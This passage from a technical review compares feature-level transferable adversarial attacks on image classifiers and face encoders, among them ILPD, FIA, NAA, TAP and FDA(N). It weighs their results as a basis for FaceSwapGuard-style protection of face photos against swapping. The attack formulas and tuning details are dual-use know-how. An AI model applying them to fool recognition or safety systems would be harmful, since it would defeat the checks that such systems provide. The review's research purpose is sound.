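$$\max_{x'}\ L\Big(g\big(h(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(h(x')-h(x))\big),\,y\Big)$$

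With γ = 10, ILPD searches for noise whose feature change would fool the upper layers even at a tenth of its size. The actual change has the same direction and is ten times as large, so the objective favors feature changes that are both large and in a harmful direction. With γ = 1, the formula is the usual output-only loss. ILPD is closer to an output-only attack than to a feature-distance attack because its gradient is still computed from the classifier's output.

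On CIFAR-10, ILPD's images changed the features less than ILA's did but raised the target's loss further, to 4.54 against 4.08. On ImageNet at ε = 8, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 13 other classifiers as targets, Li and colleagues report these averages:

| Attack | Average success on 13 targets |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4% |
| Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) | 46.4% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 46.9% |
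| Regression-guided attack | 47.0% |
| ILPD | 57.1% |

An attack that randomly resized the input and used an output-only loss did as well as either of the older feature-based attacks. ILPD's lead was largest against newer architectures. It fooled BEiT, a vision transformer, 25.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the regression-guided attack.

ILPD also depended less on the choice of layer. Splitting ResNet-50 at any of its first eleven positions gave more than 53%. This may matter as much as the higher peak to an attacker who cannot test on the target.

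The ILPD paper attributes the gain to a closer match between the surrogate's and target's gradients. As an ordinary attack proceeds, the surrogate's prediction error on the image grows much larger than the target's, and the two networks' gradients become less alike. Shrinking the feature change limits the surrogate's error, so its gradient remains a better approximation of the target's. In tests on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, ILPD's gradients matched the targets' more closely, especially after the first 20 steps.

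### Weighting activations by their effect on the decision

Activations can raise or lower the score for the correct label. If the label is "zebra", an activation that responds to stripes raises the score, while one that responds to water may lower it. An attacker wants to suppress the first and strengthen the second. A plain distance between clean and adversarial features grows when either activation changes in either direction, so maximizing it can remove evidence against the correct label.

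Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, take the sign and weight of each activation from the gradient of the surrogate's score for the true class. If that gradient is positive, raising the activation helps the classifier, so the attack lowers it. A gradient from a single photo is noisy and partly specific to the surrogate. They therefore blank out a random 30% of the pixels, compute the gradient, and average over 30 such copies:

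$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{30}\frac{\partial\, s_y(x\odot M_n)}{\partial F_l},\qquad \min_{x'}\ \sum \bar\Delta\odot F_l(x')$$

Here s_y is the score for the true class before conversion to probabilities, M_n is the n-th random mask, and C scales the result to length 1. The masks destroy fine detail but leave the object recognisable, so weights tied to the object should remain after averaging. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the projection formula with w = −Δ̄.

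Their comparison at ε = 16 includes NRDM, an older attack that simply maximises the distance between clean and perturbed features at one layer. It also includes FDA, which uses a cruder rule: it lowers activations that are above the average across channels at their grid position and raises the rest. Averaging their results over the six unseen classifiers for each surrogate gives:

| Surrogate | Momentum attack on class scores | Plain distance (NRDM) | Crude weights (FDA) | Importance weights (FIA) |
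|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 78.8% | 96.0% |

The plain distance did better than the output-only loss by 6 to 10 points with three surrogates. With VGG-16 it did worse by 10 points, and it was worse on every unseen target. The loss with importance weights did better than both in every comparison. In a separate ablation, Wang, Guo and colleagues kept the layer fixed and compared an unweighted difference, weights from the clean photo alone, and the averaged weights. The averaged weights did best by a wide margin in every case.

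A gradient can still understate an activation's importance. Once a classifier is almost certain of its answer, a small change in a decisive activation barely moves the score, so the gradient there is close to zero. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, avoid this saturation by brightening the photo gradually from black. They average the gradient over 30 points along the way and multiply it by how far the activation has risen from its value for the black image:

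$$A_j\approx\big(y_j-y_j^{\text{black}}\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\big(y(x_m)\big)$$

Here y_j is the value of activation j, x_m is the m-th partly brightened photo, and F is the classifier's output. Before approximation, the attributions add up to F, so each is one activation's share of the output. The approximation assumes that gradients from the layers below the activation are uncorrelated, along the path, with gradients from the layers above. The approximation saves nearly a million gradient computations at each of the n points.

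The attack, NAA, then minimises the total attribution. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception-v4 85.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for FIA. The gap was wider on classifiers trained on adversarial images. Against the most resistant of these, NAA succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for FIA, 8.1% for the momentum attack on class scores and 5.1% for the plain distance.

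Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to large attributions, to small ones, and to those of one sign. None of these schemes beat treating all attributions alike. The gain came from the attributions themselves and their signs.

### Updating the direction during the attack

FIA's weights stay fixed throughout the search, so its loss is linear in the features and its gradient with respect to the feature map is the same at every step. *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks amount to a single step along the importance direction in feature space, however many steps they take in pixels. P2FA takes several importance-guided steps in feature space, then searches for pixels that produce the resulting features.

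In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, P2FA ranked second among attacks that replace the cross-entropy loss, behind BFA, another feature-based attack. ILPD also did well, and attacks that refine FIA's weights consistently beat FIA.

How often to update the weights is less settled. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) updates them at each step and uses momentum to retain information from earlier steps. With four surrogates attacked together, this fooled five hardened classifiers 93.2% to 97.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% to 93.5% for FIA. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) instead computes the weights once, from the original image, on the grounds that weights recomputed during the attack depend more and more on the surrogate. Momentum may reduce this dependence by keeping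 the early weights in the average. The two attacks target different kinds of classifier, so their results do not settle which choice is better.

### What an undirected sum gains and loses

FaceSwapGuard's distance has no w, so the random starting noise and crops determine which way each activation first moves. The squared-error term then pushes it further the same way. In the projection attacks, w sets the direction, and it comes from the classifier's loss or score.

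The cosine term in FaceSwapGuard's distance compares the perturbed features with the clean ones. It rewards turning away from the clean features in any direction, so it does not supply a guide. Guo and colleagues' normalised test instead used the cosine between the feature change and a learned guide.

Rewarding a larger feature change is still useful. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that an attack that ignores size leaves much of its pixel budget unused, which the squared-error term prevents. Maximizing a plain distance also gives better directions than their random guides, because the search finds the directions in which small pixel changes move the surrogate's features most. Other networks may share some of those directions, which would explain why NRDM usually beat the output-only loss.

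The lack of direction is still a drawback because the search uses some pixels to change activations that the target ignores. As in the toy example with two targets, movement that helps against one target can also cancel out against another. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) also finds that the Euclidean distance is inaccurate when the maps are misaligned, with one a shifted or rotated version of the other.

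### Is "away from this person" a direction?

At the clean photo, a classifier's cross-entropy loss has a definite gradient towards a lower probability for the true class. An identity encoder has no such class. The defender wants to move the embedding away from the person in the photo, and on a sphere of 512-number embeddings, 511 independent directions lower the cosine similarity equally well. This aim therefore determines how far the embedding should move but not in which direction.

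This is less of a problem at the embedding, because every increase in the angle brings the photo closer to a failed match on the surrogate. But the search will move the embedding in whichever direction is easiest for that encoder, and another encoder may barely respond to it. Zhong and Deng's attack transferred well between encoders, but it does not test this, because it moved each face towards a particular other person. A defender could also choose a decoy face and move the photo's embedding towards it.

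A loss that only pushes intermediate features away from their clean values gives the attack too little direction. A face encoder learns to ignore pose and lighting, but its middle layers tend to group faces by viewing angle. Noise could therefore change the features in those layers a lot by imitating a turned head, and the later layers would discard most of the change.

The methods above could supply the missing direction if the embedding distance replaced the classification loss. The regression needs only a feature change and a loss value at each step, and the embedding distance provides the second. For importance weights, averaging over masked or blurred copies gets around the zero gradient at the clean photo. ILPD's version for an encoder would be

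$$\max_{x'}\ 1-\cos\Big(g\big(h(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(h(x')-h(x))\big),\,E(x)\Big)$$

where h and g are now the lower and upper parts of the encoder E. Noise that only imitated a turned head would score poorly, because g would discard most of it before the comparison. The search would need a random start, as FaceSwapGuard's does. The experiments behind all three methods used classifiers, so how much they would gain on faces is unknown.

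## Adding layers, and keeping the output loss

Most feature-based attacks on classifiers replace the output loss with a loss on one middle layer. TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations) and FDA(N) instead keep the output loss and add feature terms from several layers. For most of its surrogate models, TAP adds a feature distance at every layer. FDA(N) adds terms from one to five layers in turn, so its results show how much each extra layer contributes.

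### TAP's objective

In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Zhou, Hou and colleagues search for the image x′ that maximises the sum of three terms:

$$\max_{x'}\ L_{CE}(x')+\lambda\sum_{d}\big\lVert T(F_d(x'))-T(F_d(x))\big\rVert_2+\eta\sum_i\big|R_i(x'-x)\big|$$

The search stays within the usual pixel budget. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second applies a transformation T to the clean and perturbed feature maps and sums the distances between them over the layers d. The third favours smooth noise, and its R_i is the average perturbation in the 3 × 3 block around pixel i. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.05 and η to 1,000 so that the terms would contribute about equally.

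They prepare each feature map in two ways. First, they rescale it so that its values run from 0 to 1, which keeps a layer with large activations from dominating the sum. Then they apply a power normalisation:

$$T(u)=\mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, this takes the square root of each value. An activation that rises from 0.01 to 0.04 then counts as much as one that rises from 0.81 to 1, since both square roots grow by 0.1. So the attack gains less from increasing activations that are already strong. Of the five values of α tried between 0 and 2, 0.5 worked best.

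FaceSwapGuard's sum includes neither step. TAP's layers still do not count equally, because TAP does not average its distance over the entries of a map. If every entry shifts by 0.1, a map of 100,000 entries adds about 32 to the sum and a map of 1,000 entries adds about 3. The early layers usually have the largest maps.

The smoothness term is included because convolutional layers average over neighbouring pixels, which tends to cancel noise that changes sign from one pixel to the next. If every pixel in a 3×3 block changes by +10, the average change is 10. If the changes alternate between +10 and −10 in a checkerboard, the average is only about 1.

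TAP's search starts at the clean image and takes five sign steps. At the clean image, the distances and the smoothness term are all zero and have no useful gradient, so cross-entropy alone determines the first step. The distances then enlarge the feature change that this step began. This makes TAP more like the guided attacks than FaceSwapGuard, whose search gets its first direction from random noise and crops.

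After the last step, the algorithm moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction it has already moved. Without this move, five steps of 3.2 could leave a pixel only 3.2 or 9.6 from its starting value. The formula Zhou and colleagues give for their BIM baseline has no such final move, so some of TAP's advantage may come from using more of the budget.

### TAP's results depend on the surrogate

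Zhou and colleagues tested TAP on 1,000 photos at ε = 16. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TAP cut Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%. The two attacks that use only the output were weaker, with BIM leaving accuracy at 67.7% and the momentum attack leaving it at 47.3%.

The other surrogates gave smaller gains. The table averages the accuracy of the four ordinarily trained classifiers that did not serve as the surrogate:

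| Surrogate | Layers in TAP's sum | BIM | Momentum | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | All | 70.2% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | All | 50.6% | 37.2% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-V2 | 15 late blocks | 56.0% | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| VGG16 | All | 25.3% | Not reported | 27.1% |

TAP beat BIM with three of the four surrogates, but it clearly beat the momentum attack with only one. The two attacks did equally well with Inception-ResNet-v2. With ResNet-V2, TAP's small lead came entirely from its results against VGG16, and the momentum attack was slightly stronger against the three Inception-type networks. TAP does not use momentum, so a fair test of the added layers would use it in both attacks.

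The sum for ResNet-V2 is the closest of the four to FaceSwapGuard's, because it covers the last 14 blocks of the third stage and the end of the fourth. Zhou and colleagues left out the other blocks because the network has so many. For an older ResNet, they used only the first two stages. With that surrogate, TAP left the targets with 36.3% accuracy on average, compared with 74.3% for the momentum attack. The momentum attack did much worse from that surrogate than from any other, so the large gap is weak evidence about the effect of early layers.

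VGG16 is the exception. There, TAP did slightly worse than BIM, leaving Inception-v4 with 28.1% accuracy compared with BIM's 24.5%. Zhou and colleagues argue that in a deep network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes before it reaches the pixels, and the intermediate distances supply a stronger one. VGG16 has fewer layers and its gradients are several orders of magnitude larger, so the intermediate distances help less.

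That explanation is incomplete, because only the relative size of the terms affects the sign step. With λ fixed at 0.05, a very large cross-entropy gradient would determine the sign for nearly every pixel, and TAP would be close to BIM. A larger λ might then help on VGG16. But Wang, Guo and colleagues compared a plain one-layer distance with a momentum attack and also found the distance weaker on VGG16, even though they had no cross-entropy term that could outweigh it. Feature distances may work poorly on that network.

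### Which of TAP's terms does the work?

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, switching off the distance term, the smoothness term or both. With both off, the attack is BIM.

Adding only the distances greatly lowered accuracy on the ordinarily trained targets, including Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-V2, but helped only slightly against classifiers trained on adversarial images. Adding only the smoothness term lowered accuracy on every adversarially trained classifier, but accuracy on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 was slightly higher than under BIM.

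Raising λ, the weight on the distances, led to the same trade-off, with the noise transferring better to ordinary classifiers and worse to hardened ones. TAP's results on hardened classifiers are therefore weak evidence for feature distances. When the noise was made using VGG16, TAP left four hardened classifiers with about 48% accuracy on average, compared with about 60% for BIM, although the two attacks performed almost equally against ordinary classifiers. The smoothness term is a more likely cause of TAP's advantage on the hardened ones.

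The ablation is good evidence that feature distances can improve an output loss. It doesn't show that many layers are better than one, because Zhou and colleagues never ran the attack with a single layer.

### FDA(N): one to five layers

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues extended their one-layer feature distribution attack to several layers. (It has nothing to do with the FDA in Wang, Guo and colleagues' comparison, which shares only the initials.) For a set S of N layers, the objective is

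$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{l\in S}\lambda_l\left[p\big(y_{tgt}\mid f_l(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2}\right]-\gamma\,H\big(f(x+\delta),y_{tgt}\big)$$

Each bracket is the earlier one-layer objective, which adds the relative feature distance to a small network's probability for the chosen class. Every layer has the same weight, λ_l = 1/N. The last term is the cross-entropy for the chosen class at the surrogate's output, which the attack lowers. The attack is called FDA(N)+xent with this term and FDA(N) without it.

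The equal weights are less arbitrary here than in FaceSwapGuard, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the relative distance does not change if a layer's activations all become ten times larger. However, the attacker must first obtain the surrogate's training data and train one small network for every layer and class. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at five layers requires 5,000 networks, although each takes little compute to train.

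The weights in the objective are tiny. For ResNet-50, η is 0.00001 and γ is 0.0001, so the class probabilities dominate at first, but they may not dominate throughout. If a small network turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid, the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. Once the network is nearly certain, the distance and cross-entropy terms can start to determine the signs of the pixel changes. Inkawhich and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain how such small weights can have large effects.

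### How they chose the layers

An exhaustive search over layer combinations would be slow, so Inkawhich and colleagues used a greedy one. On 200 held-out photos, they

1. attacked each layer alone and kept the best;
2. tried every other layer alongside it and kept the best partner;
3. repeated this until they had five layers, where the gains levelled off.

For ResNet-50, the search first picked the fifth block of the third stage, then the last block of the second stage, then the second block of the third stage. The fourth pick was the closest to the output. These layers span much of the network and fall on both sides of the single best one, unlike FaceSwapGuard's unbroken run of layers ending at the last one.

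The search gave a different result when the surrogate had learned an easier task. Inkawhich and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 to sort photos into 15 broad classes, such as "bird" and "fish". The best single layer was the first block of the fourth stage, and the five chosen layers were blocks 11 to 15 of the network's 16. Summing over late layers is therefore sometimes a good choice, and the best layers depend on what the surrogate learned. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *FSPGD* (2025) again found that attacks on middle layers transferred best and attacks on late layers overfitted.

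### Targeted success for each added layer

For each pair of networks, Inkawhich and colleagues took 15,000 photos that both networks classified correctly and attacked each photo towards five random classes, at ε = 16 with ten steps. The table gives the targeted success rate in both directions between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The row for no layers is a momentum attack on the output alone.

| Intermediate layers | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Same, plus cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Same, plus cross-entropy |
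|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0% | – | 2.3% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

From ResNet-50, cross-entropy alone reached 3.0% and one layer alone reached 19.4%, but the two together reached 40.3%, far more than their sum. Five layers without cross-entropy reached 38.6%. An attacker who already has a good single layer therefore gains about as much from restoring the output loss as from adding four layers, and the output loss needs no extra networks. Over all eight pairs, one layer with cross-entropy averaged 34.1%, five layers without it averaged 36.7%, and five layers with it averaged 46.9%.

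With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the second and third layers together added less than two points, while the fourth, the closest to the output, added more than 21. The fourth layer added only about 8 points when the objective already included cross-entropy. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, including cross-entropy cut the fourth layer's gain from 7 points to 2. A late layer and the output loss seem to have partly the same effect, so an attack that already uses one gains less from adding the other.

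Inkawhich and colleagues chose ResNet-50's layers by testing on DenseNet-121, which is also the target in the first two columns of results, though the search used different photos. The layers also worked on targets not used in the search. Success rose from 13.6% with one layer to 43.5% with five layers plus cross-entropy against VGG16, and from 7.1% to 22.9% against MobileNetV2.

A larger concern is that the one-layer baseline was weaker here than in the earlier paper. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, at the same budget, the one-layer attack reached 20.4%, down from 30.9%. The small networks had changed from two hidden layers of neurons to a leaner convolutional design, and other settings may have changed too. Five layers with cross-entropy still did far better, at 50.1%, but the gain from the extra layers would be smaller measured against the older figure.

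Two further experiments also support adding layers. In one, the attack started from random noise instead of a photo, had no pixel budget, and ran for 200 steps. With cross-entropy in the objective, the success rate for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 46.9% with one layer, and rose to 58.6%, 64.0% and 65.8% as Inkawhich and colleagues added a second, third and fourth. An output-only attack reached 10.1%. The other experiment compared adding layers with adding surrogate models, a standard way to improve transfer. FDA(N) with a single surrogate did better than ensembles of up to five networks in almost all cases. The ensembles improved most when they gained a network from the same family as the target.

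### Ordinary errors rise less, and cross-entropy lowers them

Those figures count only attacks that produced the chosen wrong class. Face protection just requires the recogniser to fail to match the right person, which is easier, so the error rate is the closer comparison.

When transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the output-only attack caused errors on 44.7% of photos, FDA(N) with one layer on 90.3%, and FDA(N) with five layers on 94.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the first layer, though a 90.3% error rate left little room for more. Adding cross-entropy lowered the error rate to 84.4% for the one-layer attack and 90.9% for the five-layer attack. Adding it lowered the error rates of both attacks for all eight pairs of networks.

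Inkawhich and colleagues consider this loss less relevant because they tuned the attacks for targeted success. Their cross-entropy term also pulls the image towards a target class instead of pushing it away from the correct one. TAP is better evidence about untargeted attacks, because its cross-entropy term pushes the image away from the original label. It caused far more errors than BIM with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The FDA(N) figures still give some reason to doubt that extra layers help untargeted attacks as much as targeted ones.

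### Where in the network the noise acts

To find out why the additions help, Inkawhich and colleagues again measured disruption, their term for how much the noise raises the chosen class's probability at each layer of the surrogate and the target. They averaged it over 5,000 adversarial images per attack.

Under the one-layer attack, the surrogate's middle-layer features indicated the chosen class with near certainty, but disruption fell sharply over the last few layers of both networks, so the final label was often a different class. Disruption in the middle layers was also higher in the surrogate than in the target network, even at layers the attack had not used.

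Adding the second layer, which is nearer the input, to the loss raised disruption in the early layers of both the surrogate and the target. Adding the third and fourth raised it in later layers. Adding cross-entropy raised it in the final few layers of both networks, where the one-layer attack had been weakest.

This account fits the success rates, particularly the overlap between the fourth layer and cross-entropy. It also explains why cross-entropy is so weak alone but so useful when added to a middle-layer loss. Alone, it changes only the surrogate's last layers and barely affects the target. Once the middle-layer loss has made the features of both networks resemble the chosen class, cross-entropy's effect on the last layers can transfer to the target too.

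An identity encoder may have a similar gap, since noise that disturbs a middle layer doesn't necessarily shift the embedding. FaceSwapGuard includes the embedding distance as the last term of its summed loss, which guards against this as long as no middle layer's term outweighs it.

### When the output loss hurts

Cross-entropy assumes that the surrogate and the target have the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues built three smaller sets of photos from ImageNet to test what happens when the classes differ. Sets A and B each have 15 broad classes and share 10 of them, but have no photos in common. For example, "bird" covers species such as magpies and jays in set A, and robins and chickadees in set B. Set C has 20 broad classes. The surrogate is always a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121.

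| Surrogate and target | Output only | One layer | One layer plus cross-entropy | Five layers | Five layers plus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, attacking B | 11.7% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| Trained on all 1,000 classes, attacking B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| Trained on C, attacking a 1,000-class model | 2.7% | 14.1% | 16.4% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

Extra layers helped in every row, and in the middle row they more than doubled the success rate. Cross-entropy helped a little in the first and last rows but lowered the five-layer attack's success rate by 9 points in the middle one. The drop was similar, at 8 points, with set A as the target of the 1,000-class surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues think the decision boundaries of a 1,000-class model and a 15-class model are too different for the surrogate's output to be a useful guide.

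A difference in classes cannot be the whole reason, because the surrogate and target in the last row also have different classes. Tuning may also contribute. The surrogates trained on A, B and C were tuned with a search for new layers and a tenfold higher cross-entropy weight, whereas the 1,000-class surrogate kept the settings from the main experiment. The 1,000-class surrogate also has narrower classes than the target, which may matter. An image needs the features that birds share for the 15-class model to classify it as a bird, but cross-entropy in the 1,000-class model also pushes the image towards features that separate one bird species from another.

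Two face recognition models are almost never trained on the same set of people, which is consistent with cross-entropy working poorly in Zhong and Deng's attacks on faces. The embedding distance doesn't use a list of classes, so the harm in the middle row is not a reason to drop that distance from a summed loss.

### Other losses that combine layers or keep the output

FDA(N) treats each layer separately and adds up the results. The multi-feature attention attack (MFAA) of Zheng, Ke and colleagues instead uses deeper layers to help choose which features to attack in shallower ones, much as importance weights do in a one-layer attack. According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, MFAA passes gradients from the deeper layers back to the shallower ones and combines them into guidance maps, which mark the features that matter most to the decision. It then disturbs those features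 step by step.

The same benchmark does not single out the number of layers as a reason for success, even where it explains why BFA and P2FA lead. Gains from newer multi-layer attacks can be modest. *Multi-Layer Feature Division Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports average improvements of 2.8% on ordinarily trained classifiers and 3.0% on adversarially trained ones. These gains are much smaller than FDA(N)'s gain from using five layers instead of one, although the comparison is loose because FDA(N) started from a low targeted success rate. The "multi" in an attack's name can also refer to something other than layers, as in *SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025), which improves importance-based attacks by using image patches of several sizes.

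Like TAP, two recent attacks combine an output loss with a feature loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, 2025) attack networks that classify hyperspectral images, which record dozens or hundreds of wavelengths at each pixel instead of three colours. Their loss combines cross-entropy with a measure of how far an intermediate feature map has moved. They argue that earlier distance losses did not steer the noise towards weakening the features of the true class.

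Their remedy is to multiply the clean feature values by a fixed factor before comparing. If an activation is 2 on the clean image and the factor is 1.5, the reference value is 3. Raising the activation brings it closer to the reference and lowering it takes it further away, so a search that maximises the distance will lower it. The distance is also above zero from the start, so the search doesn't need a random start. They then weight each channel by its variance within the feature map, to concentrate on the channels that affect the classification most.

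The same method could work in a face encoder, where it would give each term of FaceSwapGuard's sum a direction. The direction would be crude, because lowering every strong activation assumes that strong activations are evidence of identity, but in a middle layer some respond to pose or lighting.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) combines the two kinds of loss to design camouflage, a pattern on a real object that makes vision systems fail. According to the paper, output losses suppress one model's predictions efficiently but generalise poorly to different networks, while feature losses transfer better between architectures but lack explicit guidance at the output. It calls output losses "shallow" and feature losses "deep", even though the output is the deepest point of a network. Its argument for combining them matches what Inkawhich and colleagues measured: the middle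 layers made the noise transfer to the unseen network, and the output loss turned the disturbed features into the intended label.

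## Tests on face images

In attacks on image classifiers, adding layers to the loss helped most when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. But someone protecting face photos only needs the match to fail. Few experiments on faces vary the layers in the loss. The most direct is FaceSwapGuard's ablation, which computes the noise with and without the intermediate layers.

### FaceSwapGuard's match rates

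The 100 source photos that Wang and colleagues fed to FaceShifter and SimSwap are celebrity portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection. After scoring the unprotected swaps, Wang and colleagues protected these photos at ε = 9 and repeated the swaps. They computed the noise once on an ArcFace encoder trained on the VGGFace2 photo collection and once on a FaceNet encoder trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The table gives the face match rate for each of the three academic recognisers and three commercial services:

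| Judge | FaceShifter, no noise | ArcFace noise | FaceNet noise | SimSwap, no noise | ArcFace noise | FaceNet noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.2% | 1.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% | 4.3% | 23.8% |
| FaceNet | 99.7% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| CosFace | 87.2% | 4.1% | 8.1% | 81.3% | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| Baidu | 91.6% | 0% | 0% | 94.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Tencent | 95.4% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 97.9% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
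| Face++ | 99.3% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The protection works on these two programs. Among the academic judges, the one with the same name as the surrogate always gave the lowest match rate. If that judge is the same network as the surrogate, its low match rates make the protection look stronger than it is, and the other judges are a better guide.

Wang and colleagues attribute ArcFace's advantage to the shared backbone, and their test on FSGAN gives this explanation some support. FSGAN is an older program that adjusts the source face to the recipient's pose and blends it in, without explicitly extracting an identity vector. On FSGAN, FaceNet noise did better than ArcFace noise with five of the six judges. Face++ matched 86.4% of unprotected swaps, 21.5% of swaps with ArcFace noise and 16.0% with FaceNet noise. FSGAN reuses the source face more directly, so some of the noise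 may survive into the swapped picture and fool the judge directly.

The defence was less consistent against Diff-AE, which edits attributes such as smiles and glasses using a diffusion model (a generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step). The match rate for edited photos fell from over 95% to 2.8% when measured with Baidu's service, but fell less with the other services. Wang and colleagues found that the defence gave little protection against edits that made skin paler.

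The FaceSwapGuard paper also compares its method with noise that maximises pixel changes in a swapping program's output. With that noise, Tencent still matched over 70% of the swaps and Face++ over 80%, compared with less than 7% for FaceSwapGuard. The two methods differ in both surrogate and loss, so the gap is evidence for attacking identity encoders, but not for including any particular layers in the loss.

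### What the intermediate layers add

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues used FaceNet as the surrogate and removed the intermediate layers, the random transformations, or both. With both removed, the search maximises the embedding distance alone. The table gives the resulting match rates:

| Program and judge | Embedding only | Plus layers | Plus transformations | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
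| FaceShifter, ArcFace | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| FaceShifter, FaceNet | 1.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| FaceShifter, CosFace | 34.2% | 21.7% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| SimSwap, ArcFace | 60.8% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 23.8% |
| SimSwap, FaceNet | 34.1% | 20.4% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| SimSwap, CosFace | 43.4% | 32.6% | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Average | 36.3% | 26.0% | 14.3% | 10.1% |

Including intermediate layers in the loss lowered the match rate in ten of twelve comparisons. With transformations, it cut SimSwap's rate from 33.5% to 23.8% when measured with ArcFace and from 22.6% to 15.5% when measured with CosFace. FaceShifter's rate fell from 14.6% to 10.6% when measured with ArcFace.

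Adding the transformations to the embedding loss lowered the average by 22 points, and adding the layers lowered it by 10. The layers removed 28% of the remaining matches without the transformations and 30% with them, and the transformations removed about 60% with or without the layers. The two additions therefore seem to work largely independently.

Because the layers helped even without transformations, misaligned feature maps cannot explain the whole gain.

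Adding the layers weakened the attack in one comparison, which used FaceShifter without transformations and measured matches with FaceNet. The match rate rose from 1.0% to 3.8%, or from 10 swaps to 38. The embedding loss attacks FaceNet's output directly, so the added terms may have diverted the search from that output. This is at most part of the explanation, because the layers cut FaceNet's match rate from 34.1% to 20.4% with SimSwap.

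Wang and colleagues report no error bars, and the effective sample is smaller than 1,000 faces because the ten swaps made from each source photo carry the same noise. The 9.7-point difference on SimSwap with ArcFace as judge would have a standard error of about 2 points if the ten outcomes were independent, and about 6 if all ten always succeeded or failed together. For the 4-point difference on FaceShifter, the same two assumptions give 1.5 and 4.7 points. These estimates treat the two versions as separate samples. Both versions use the same photos, which should make the comparison more precise, but the smaller gains could still be partly due to chance.

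The ablation also leaves out the ArcFace surrogate, which gave the best protection on these two programs. Wang and colleagues do not report in the main text how the results change with the starting layer k. They compare the output-only loss with only one sum, which they do not specify, so a different sum could have done better or worse.

### The visual distance hardly changed

Wang and colleagues added the intermediate layers partly to make the swapped face look less like the victim. They measured this with LPIPS, where a higher value means a larger visible difference.

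| Version | FaceShifter | SimSwap |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.5426 | 0.5368 |
| Embedding only | 0.5442 | 0.5482 |
| Plus layers | 0.5440 | 0.5386 |
| Plus transformations | 0.5457 | 0.5390 |
| Plus both | 0.5458 | 0.5397 |

With the transformations, adding the layers raised the distance by 0.0001 on FaceShifter and 0.0007 on SimSwap. Without the transformations, it lowered the distance on both programs. The plain embedding loss gave the largest distance on SimSwap, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the full method maximises the visual difference. Elsewhere they report 0.5486 for the full method on FaceShifter, which differs from the figure used here by 0.0028, many times the 0.0001 gain from adding the layers.

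LPIPS may be a poor measure for this purpose. Even an unprotected swap differs from the source photo in pose, background and hairstyle, so its LPIPS distance from the source is already about 0.54. Replacing the face with a stranger's adds little to that distance. The match rates are therefore the only good evidence in the ablation that the layers matter.

### Label losses against embedding losses

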